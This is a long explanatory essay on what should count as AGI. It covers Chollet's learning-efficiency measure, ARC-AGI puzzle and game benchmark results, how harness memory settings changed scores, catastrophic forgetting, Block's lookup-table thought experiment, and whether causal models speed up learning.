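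The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the LessWrong article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), starts from what people can do that other animals can't. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also drive cars and do algebra, although their ancestors did neither and evolution hasn't had time to adapt them to these tasks. Yudkowsky accepts that people aren't perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, even though calculus is objectively much simpler. An AGI would likewise be able to learn a great variety of domains, including ones it knew nothing about when it started running. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how efficiently it must learn, though people do have to learn within a lifetime.

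Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), distinguishes two ways of building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system for each task, much as engineers had to design separate ways of using electricity for lighting, heating and transport. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned before to do new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo expected the task-based approach to work where data is plentiful, but to work poorly for jobs such as running a company, where nobody can supply millions of practice attempts. Unlike Chollet, Ngo has no reason to discount a system's earlier learning when judging it, because the generalisation-based approach relies on applying that learning to new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues take a similar view and measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

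### Where does pretraining belong?

Language models are trained on far more text before their first conversation than a person could read in a lifetime. Whether they learn efficiently depends largely on how we count that training.

If pretraining counts as experience, the system to assess is the untrained network together with its training procedure. This fits one of Chollet's examples, in which the intelligent system is the procedure that trains a network to play a game, and the trained network is the skilled program it produces. But a trained language model can pick up new patterns during a conversation, so it makes sense to assess how well the model itself learns.

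If pretraining counts as priors instead, measurement begins with the finished model. Suppose that for some task the pretraining text offered 20 units of relevant information, from which the model kept only 40% of the solution. It then learns the rest from 0.6 units of new experience. Treating pretraining as priors gives a score of at most

0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6,

while treating it as experience gives at most

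1 / (20 + 0.6) ≈ 0.05.

These invented numbers illustrate how the same model can look like an excellent learner or a terrible one. The value for priors can't exceed 1, no matter how much text the model learned them from.

Pretraining passes on much more to a language model than evolution does to a child. That makes evolution a weak comparison for anyone who wants to argue that a model's pretraining shouldn't count as its experience, just as the lives of a child's ancestors don't count as the child's. Chollet points out that evolution can encode in our genes only things that matter for survival and stay the same for a very long time, so people are born with little detailed knowledge. Pretraining can give a model tax law and last year's football results. Wang adds that evolution produces changes without regard to experience and then keeps the ones that succeed, whereas learning bases its changes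 on experience. By that test pretraining is learning, since the training procedure works out each change to the weights from the text.

School is a better comparison. An adult who starts a new job has had some twenty years of learning, and her employer doesn't count those years when judging how quickly she learns the work. If we want to know whether a finished model learns as well as an educated adult, we should count only what each needs after meeting the new task. Everything from the beginning should count if we want to know which training method makes the best use of data. Whether a particular system is an AGI seems closer to the first question, because it concerns the system people will use rather than how it was made.

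This solution works only if the tasks are new to both the model and the adult. Otherwise, the model may only be recalling an answer. It is hard to judge from outside how often this happens, and there may be no sharp boundary between recalling an answer and working it out. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo understood Yudkowsky to regard GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo disagreed. He saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them in more abstract terms. If so, training a system on more data to improve its skill may also give it some ability to learn, at least when the data is varied enough.

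### Does it matter how a system got its skill?

A patient with a tumour has no reason to care whether the software that found it learned from a hundred scans or ten million. Similarly, a system that can break into a bank's computers is equally dangerous to the bank whether it learns quickly or has memorised every known attack. Chollet partly agrees, calling skill at a task a "perfectly appropriate" measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. Wang also accepts that a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one where conditions rarely change.

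This is a strong objection to ignoring skill, but users also need systems to cope with things they weren't prepared for. When a disease is new, for example, there are few scans to learn from. Bennett argues that far more problems have little data than a lot, and that a model that needs many examples will also handle unusual cases badly. If so, slow learning would cause poor performance, which would give users a reason to care about it. Learning speed also matters for safety, because if a system learns quickly, a list of its skills can be out of date soon after testing.

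But these are reasons to care about how fast a system learns with all the knowledge it has, and they don't justify deducting that knowledge. A system that can work out in a day how to make a poison because it has read all of chemistry is as dangerous as one that can do so after reading almost none. In Chollet's terms, users and safety testers should care about how much further experience the system needs (E) and how long it takes to get it, but not about how much prior knowledge it has (P).

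Deducting prior knowledge is more useful for predicting performance where that knowledge no longer helps. Someone who watched people finish the original video game in under two minutes, and ignored what the players already knew about keys and ladders, would have greatly underestimated how long they would take on the version without cues.

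## How well do AI systems now learn unfamiliar tasks?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real AI system, because it depends on the shortest program that solves each task. His practical substitute is ARC, which began as a set of puzzles and now includes games. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests and hold contests.

The best models have now nearly solved all three generations of the ARC-AGI benchmark. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third.

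### From puzzles to games

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. This is a much smaller, invented one:

| Example 1 | Result | Example 2 | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⬛🟥⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 🟥⬛🟦 | ⬛⬛🟦 | 🟥⬛🟦 |
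| ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ |
| 🟦⬛⬛ | 🟦🟥⬛ | ⬛🟥⬛ | 🟥🟥⬛ | 🟦⬛⬛ |

Only red squares fall. The first example would also fit a rule that everything falls, but in the second, a blue square stays in the air. In the test grid, the red square should therefore drop one row and stop on top of the blue one. The solver has to assume that objects don't pass through each other, because neither example shows a red square landing on anything.

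Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

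ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, so a typical puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24%, but GPT-5.5 had reached 85% by April 2026. Most people don't solve all of these puzzles either. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on one set of the easier, first-generation puzzles.

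One of the foundation's two main reasons for replacing puzzles with games is that developers can defeat the puzzle format by brute force. They can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of bare numbers, described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini had evidently seen ARC material in training, although the example doesn't show how much of its score was due to that material.

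The other reason is that a puzzle supplies all the information needed to solve it. Someone in a new job or a strange city has to find information, and often has to decide what to aim for. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore consists of 135 turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

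Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private.

The ARC-AGI-3 games seem to require abilities that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't. In ARC Prize's results, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles but only 2.55% on the games.

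### What counts as 100%

The scoring rewards players for learning a game in few moves. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the AI takes a, its score for the level is

(h / a)².

An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The score for a level can go slightly above 100%, but the score for a whole game can't. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

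Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores

(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

If a system completes only the first level and takes twice as many actions as people do, it scores 1/15 × 25%, or about 1.7%. A system can therefore make some early progress and still score near zero.

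ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two people finished each one. Its figures for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, show that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. So an AI that scores 100% has done much better than a typical person at these games.

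### From under 1% to nearly 100%

These are some of the scores on the private games. The standard harness is the same minimal software for every model. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, lets a model use its developer's memory features. ARC Prize published the figures for March to September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the later scores with the standard harness.

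| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four leading models tested when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The next models did no better. One reason is that they often noticed what a key did without working out how to use it, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found from 160 recordings of their games.

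In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the bucket by its fourth move and the key that applied paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two actions. In a different game, it finished the first level in 37 moves by luck, using the false theory that a click teleported its character. It kept to that theory on the next level and never recovered. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout, much as misleading pictures had slowed people down in the video game experiment by Dubey and colleagues.

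GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

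Astra costs much more per game than human players. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game when it had to rely on notes. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed three changes to make, in order, to mechanisms drawn in colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the player's position and which square on the screen worked each control. In a separate test where it could also run code, Astra wrote small programs for a maze game. It began with one for finding routes, then added others for combat and for moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen.

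ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of whether AI can efficiently build "causal world models" and reach goals without specific instructions, and concludes that "Astra clears this bar". The notes and programs support this conclusion because they contain rules about what each action changes, and Astra used those rules to plan.

But these are easy conditions for discovering causes. The player sees the result of each action at once, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful trial may be enough. Astra had more trouble with the faulty greenhouses and data centres in *ACED*, where it found and explained a good repair only 43% of the time.

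Developers have also been able to train models on similar games since the public ones came out in March. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which limits how much this training could help, but it could still help somewhat.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal.

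### Why the harness mattered so much

OpenAI had already found a gap like Astra's in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but was very bad at simple games, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two causes.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief comments it had made on them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square there was room for only

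175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42 frames.

A single level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, so Sol could forget the start of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of deleting the oldest part. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

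The later results for Astra suggest that memory mattered more than extra reasoning. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the provider adapter at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

ARC Prize had argued in March that tests for AGI should not use special harnesses. According to The Decoder, Chollet reasoned that ordinary people can play the games without instructions or tools, so an AGI should not need hand-crafted prompts either. ARC Prize had also hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another, which suggests that much of the skill came from the researchers.

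But a setting that preserves a model's own reasoning contains no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepted this after OpenAI's study. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to all customers. He thought comparing companies' models under different settings could still be a problem, but was acceptable if testers reported the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

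With the standard harness, a model must predict what it will need later and write it down, because its earlier reasoning isn't kept. The resulting score is useful for comparing companies and for measuring how well a model takes notes. The score with the provider adapter measures something closer to the product people use. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter is the better guide to how well it learns a game, because people in the baseline group also remembered their earlier thinking. The choice can also change which model ranks first, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter.

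High scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% with a harness that gave it a memory and let it write code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 99% from two Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. They reran games that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result, which could only raise the total. ARC Prize has released a harness that learns nothing and scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

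### What small systems can do

On 4 December, ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest. Entrants had to run their systems without internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as Astra because they run on their developers' computers. The winners also had to publish their code. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the conditions for ARC-AGI-3: hidden games, a single graphics processor and a nine-hour limit.

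Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed its grand prize. So systems that anyone can download are now good at learning unfamiliar games, although still well behind the best commercial ones.

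*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked system that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model. Frieder shrank the model by removing some of its parts and storing many of its weights less precisely. For the puzzles, several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs to turn the example inputs into the outputs. Another stage then compared and revised the answers.

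For the games, each copy tried a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code, which it could consult after the original conversation had become too long to keep. This system scored 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes the results to many design choices working together.

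According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for the contest's best paper with a system that uses another kind of memory. It keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, which the model can search by writing code. The model doesn't have to predict which details it will need, as it would when taking notes.

### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, designed so that people can finish it in about 20 minutes. A player has to remember lessons from one level to the next, which ARC Prize calls continual learning. But the notes in the standard harness last for only one game, so the scores don't show whether Astra would learn its fiftieth game faster than its first, or remember the first a month later. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of ability in the 2025 test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues.

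A language model can learn after its original training in three ways.

A model can learn from its context, which is everything it can currently read. If a user explains that "blick" means a red square, the model can use the word at once. This learning is fast, but the context has limited space, and the model doesn't keep what it learned there after the conversation ends.

An AI system can learn from notes and files that the harness saves outside the model and puts back into the context later. These can last indefinitely, and people can read them, correct them or copy them to other systems. But the model has to save the right things and find them again. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. A radiologist could fill a notebook with rules for spotting tumours, but a reader who had never looked at a scan would still miss many tumours.

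A model can learn an unfamiliar task through further training, which changes its weights. This can build in habits and perceptual skills that are hard to express in words, and the model doesn't have to look them up. The main danger is that new learning damages old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with a single weight, w, shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts

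y = w × x,

and training on a first task sets w to 2, which is correct for that task. A second task needs w to be 3. If developers now train the network only on the second task, w moves to 3, and every answer to the first is 50% too high. Real networks have billions of weights, so they can often find values that suit both tasks, but different skills still share many of the same weights. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training or by putting new skills in separate weights. Both methods add cost, especially for a company that wants its model to learn different things for millions of customers.

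Some ARC systems change their weights during a test, a method called test-time training. A system using this method scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024, and the 2025 winner used it too. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an extreme version, in which a small network starts with random weights. The network trains on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers, and learns a separate set of numbers to represent each puzzle's rule. It then predicts the missing grids.

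The system does learn from new data, but it doesn't build on that learning over time, because Vakde trains the network from scratch for each test. Frieder's system did no training on the test games. The recent successes on ARC are therefore good evidence that AI systems can learn quickly from their context and files, but weak evidence that they can keep learning for years, as people do in a job.

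### How much data do models need?

By a common estimate, a child meets at most about 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 11 trillion words. The ratio is

11 trillion / 100 million = 110,000.

The comparison is crude because children also learn from what they see, touch and do, and because the model learned many more subjects than any child. Still, such a large difference suggests that pretraining uses language data far less efficiently than people do.

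AI systems can learn much more efficiently after pretraining than during it. Astra, for example, needed about half as many actions as people to complete a level of an unfamiliar game. If we count its pretraining, however, Astra learned these games far less efficiently than people.

Experiments with very small systems suggest that so much data isn't always necessary. Vakde's network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. GPT-4o, trained on much of the internet, scored 5% on the benchmark, although unlike Vakde's network it wasn't trained on the test puzzles' examples. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

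These networks can do little except solve ARC puzzles, which suit them because, as Vakde notes, the training set contains every concept needed for the evaluation set. The network therefore has to combine familiar ideas rather than discover new ones. On ARC-AGI-2, the network solved only 7% of the puzzles.

People can also replace data with knowledge they write in by hand. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Much of the relevant knowledge was there from the start, so counting only the training data would make the program look extraordinarily efficient. Chollet's measure would deduct the built-in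 knowledge as priors.

### Does external memory count?

Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and searches as workarounds for a missing memory. The ARC results partly support this view. Astra's score fell by 37 percentage points when it had to rely on notes it had chosen to keep, which suggests that the notes were a poor substitute for remembering its own reasoning. But the provider adapter also left the model's weights unchanged, and the information it preserved outside them was enough for Astra to solve nearly every game.

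The people in ARC Prize's study had no scratch pad and could not run code, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results with these more elaborate tools as the combined performance of the model and tools. This is a good reason not to compare those results directly with the human baseline, but Burnell and colleagues would still test the model with its tools, because people will use it that way.

Where remembered information comes from seems to matter more than where the system stores it. A system has learned a rule if it discovers the rule and saves it in a file, but not if a programmer put the rule there. Memory software that works on any task leaves the learning to the system, while a harness full of strategies for particular games supplies what its designer learned. Many harnesses are somewhere in between, and testing them on games their designers have never seen, as ARC Prize did, is a good way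 to tell how much they depend on the designer.

Testers could find out by experiment whether files are good enough to replace learning in the weights. They could give a system a long series of related tasks over several weeks, then compare its performance on the last task with that of a fresh copy. If the experienced system needs 20 actions where the fresh copy needs 80, its earlier learning has helped. Testers could then repeat the first task to see whether the system has forgotten anything. They should include skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a faulty part by its appearance, because written notes are most likely to fail there.

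## If a system performs at human level, do the other requirements add anything?

Suppose a machine could do every office job as well as the people who do it now. If someone still says that AGI requires a causal model, they could mean any of three things:

- As a definition, it means that a machine without a causal model isn't an AGI, whatever it can do. No experiment could refute this. A critic would have to argue that the definition sorts machines badly.
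- As a claim about practical need, it means that nobody could reach human-level performance without a causal model. One machine that did so would refute it. The theorem about robust agents is a claim of this kind, though it covers only agents far more robust than people.
- As a claim about evidence, it means that a machine that has done well so far is more likely to do well in new cases if it has a causal model. To test this, researchers would have to compare many machines, since a few exceptions wouldn't matter.

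People often confuse what a definition of general intelligence includes with what a machine needs to reason well. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues include sight in their test battery because most educated adults can see, not because they found that machines need sight to reason well. In fact, training on images has improved models' reasoning about text only slightly.

Long projects seem to need lasting memory in practice, but a definition of general intelligence that required it would exclude a machine that managed such projects with a good filing system instead.

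People can also mistake a sign that a system will perform well for a requirement. A hospital might sensibly prefer a diagnostic program that relies on the causes of a disease, hoping that it will also work on other patients. But a program that relies on symptoms may work elsewhere too, because symptoms are often much the same from one hospital to the next.

Even if a machine needs a causal model to perform at human level, that is a poor reason to add one to the definition. Every machine that performs at human level would already have a causal model, so the requirement wouldn't change which machines qualify. If human-level performance is possible without a causal model, the requirement would exclude machines that achieve it that way.

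### A machine that looks up its replies

The best argument for including something besides performance in the definition is a thought experiment about the Turing test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

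Block's imagined machine could carry on any one-hour conversation, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but the grandmasters came up with all the moves.

Block adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if its tape had come together by accident, with no programmers involved. So his objection is that the machine only finds matches, whereas Chollet's objection to Deep Blue was that the programmers had supplied the intelligence. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system. He doesn't require a system to think as people do, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

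The machine could also handle more than text. A camera with a fixed number of pixels can produce only a finite number of different one-hour films, so in principle programmers could store a sensible movement for a robot to make after each one. The robot would then accept every kind of input and could do any job.

Block's machine would also seem to learn and to understand causes. If the judge explained that "blick" means a red square, the matching stored conversations would then use the word correctly. If the judge asked what happens to the weather when someone pushes a barometer needle, the stored reply would be right. Adding tests of learning or causal knowledge to the human-level definition would therefore not exclude the machine, and only a condition on how it works inside could.

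### Why nobody could build it

Block gives a rough count of the conversations. He supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them:

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

Storing a single reply to each remark would save a lot of space, since only the judge's 50 or so sentences could then vary. But that still leaves (10^15)^50 = 10^750 conversations, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

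Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, worked out how long a conversation the largest possible table could handle. He estimated that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information, then generously rounded this up to 10^200. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of cases to store, so the table would run out after about

log₂(10^200) ≈ 664 bits.

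At roughly 5 bits per English word, this is about 130 words, or less than a minute of speech. His later calculation, described in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), lowers the limit to a few seconds.

Any real machine that passes a longer test must therefore be much more compact than a table. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10^40 entries, while the method children learn at school fits on a page. So a program of ordinary size that multiplies random 20-digit numbers correctly must be using some method.

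Some of Block's critics argue that a compact program that could hold a conversation would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it worked with so little storage. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He finds it very interesting but declines to endorse it, partly because it would make having a mind depend on how efficiently a program works.

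The reply is partly convincing. A compact program can't store an answer for everything, so it has to rely on regularities, and for conversation these would probably include many causal ones. But the multiplication program is also compact, and it never learns. A compact conversational program could likewise do all its learning before its developers released it. Compactness is therefore a better argument that a machine needs knowledge of the world than that it must keep learning.

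Shieber also argues that testers can rule out a table without looking inside the machine. Suppose they pick 1,000 conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could handle at most half of all possible conversations, the chance of doing that well would be about 1 in 10^27. Yet a table covering even half of them would be impossibly large.

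Real testers, though, tend to ask predictable questions, and a table of ordinary size can answer many of them. Although Block's machine is impossible, systems that have memorised part of a test are a common problem.

### Does it matter that the machine is impossible?

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. He accepted in an internet forum post as NedBlock (2010) that nobody could build it, but wrote "that is OK because the point is a conceptual one". He also thinks critics who require compactness have conceded his argument, since how much a machine stores is a fact about its internal workings.

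Block doesn't think compactness is enough either. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It wouldn't need a gigantic table of conversations, but he suspects that it still wouldn't be intelligent. He admits that his argument for this is incomplete, and the example is much less persuasive than the table example, because the computer would be reproducing everything that your brain does.

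McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even the table clearly lacks intelligence. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance and storing them. McDermott argues that if someone did this automatically to a program with a mind, the table might be a faster version of the same mind. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also defends behavioural definitions, but argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent.

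Block's example seems to refute the view that being intelligent *means* behaving as an intelligent person would. But "AGI" is a technical term, and people can define it to suit their purpose. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who think Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his test would think. Someone who defines AGI to predict how real machines will affect the job market can likewise ignore machines that couldn't exist.

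Someone who wants "AGI" to imply real thought has more reason to add a condition on how the system works. But Block says only that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has something to do with principles of learning and problem-solving. He doesn't argue for a causal model or fast learning in particular.

### Can a system have one without the others?

If the four proposals always went together, it would hardly matter which one people chose. They don't, as these examples show.

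| What the system has | Example that lacks the other three | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level performance | Block's machine, limited to typed text | No, only imaginable |
| Many kinds of input | Gato | Yes |
| A causal model | Hand-written equations for the solar system | Yes |
| Fast learning | Vakde's small puzzle-solving network | Yes, for one kind of puzzle |

Gato is the least certain example. It was mediocre at most tasks and needed a great many demonstrations, but it may have picked up some causal knowledge that nobody tested for.

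Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that equations for a physical system can predict the effects of interventions, but that an intelligent person usually has to write them. We can use Newton's equations to work out what would happen if a rocket pushed a planet, but the equations don't get better with experience.

A system can also learn fast while being wrong about the cause. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food may avoid that food from then on, even if the illness came from a researcher's injection.

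People provide real cases too, including some who are not blind or deaf. Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery in 1953, could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events afterwards. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. His case suggests that someone without much lasting learning can do well on an hour's test but would struggle to manage a job or a household.

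Of the four requirements, human-level performance is the only one without a real example of a system that meets it alone. This is weak evidence that a system needs the other three to reach that level. Until recently, only people performed at human level, and we can't tell from a single species which of its abilities were necessary.

### Why causal knowledge might speed up learning

Schölkopf and colleagues give a reason to expect a system with causal models to learn fast. The processes that make up the world are largely separate, so when something changes, most of them stay the same. A learner that represents each process separately can relearn only the part that changed and keep the rest.

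Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different proportions of high stations, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. With some invented numbers:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that are high up | 50% | 20% |
| High stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% |
| All stations that are cold | 55% | 34% |
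| Cold stations that are high up | 82% | 53% |
| Warm stations that are high up | 11% | 3% |

The top three rows describe the stations from cause to effect, and the bottom three describe the same stations from effect to cause. Either set is enough to calculate the other. But a learner that moves from A to B must change only one number if it stored the top three rows, and all three numbers if it stored the bottom three.

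The general idea, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) proposes using this idea in reverse. A program would look for the description of its data that lets it adapt fastest and treat that description as a clue to the causes.

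The advantage of a causal description depends on what changes. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares causal and reverse descriptions of a cause and an effect that can each take K values. If the cause changes, the causal description needs updates to K numbers and the reverse one to K² + K, which is 10 and 110 when K is ten. If someone changes the effect directly, such as by heating the weather stations, the reverse description sometimes needs less adjustment.

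Experiments on real data have been less encouraging. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, income and voting. They trained some programs only on likely causes of the outcome and others on all available information, then tested them on a different group of people. The programs that used all the information were more accurate on the new group in all 16 tasks. For diabetes, the likely causes included education and past smoking, while the full data also included effects of the disease, such as high blood pressure.

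Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, which is about how badly a predictor could do after very large changes. A theorem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, covers every way the surroundings might vary. The changes in the real data were evidently milder.

The experiments also tested only predicting from causes alone, which is narrower than having a causal model. Someone who knows that diabetes raises blood pressure can use high blood pressure as a sign of diabetes, and also knows that lowering blood pressure won't cure diabetes. The results are therefore good evidence against predicting from causes alone, but weak evidence against learning what the causes are. Developers can't find the causes just by looking for patterns that hold in all their data, because misleading patterns can be stable too, as *Causal-Driven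 Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) warns.

Skill at causal reasoning seems to carry over to new subjects. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), researchers trained a language model on questions about invented causal systems written as nonsense computer code. The model got better at questions about new systems of that kind and at medical questions written in ordinary English. This doesn't show that causal skill helps a model learn other things, such as a language or a game.

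*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) treats causal models and fast learning as parts of a single account of human thought, along with intuitive theories of physics and psychology and the ability to build new ideas from familiar ones. For example, someone faced with an unfamiliar coffee machine recognises a water tank, a heater and a filter, and knows roughly what each does. They have also learned from other gadgets to try one button at a time, so they have very little left to find out.

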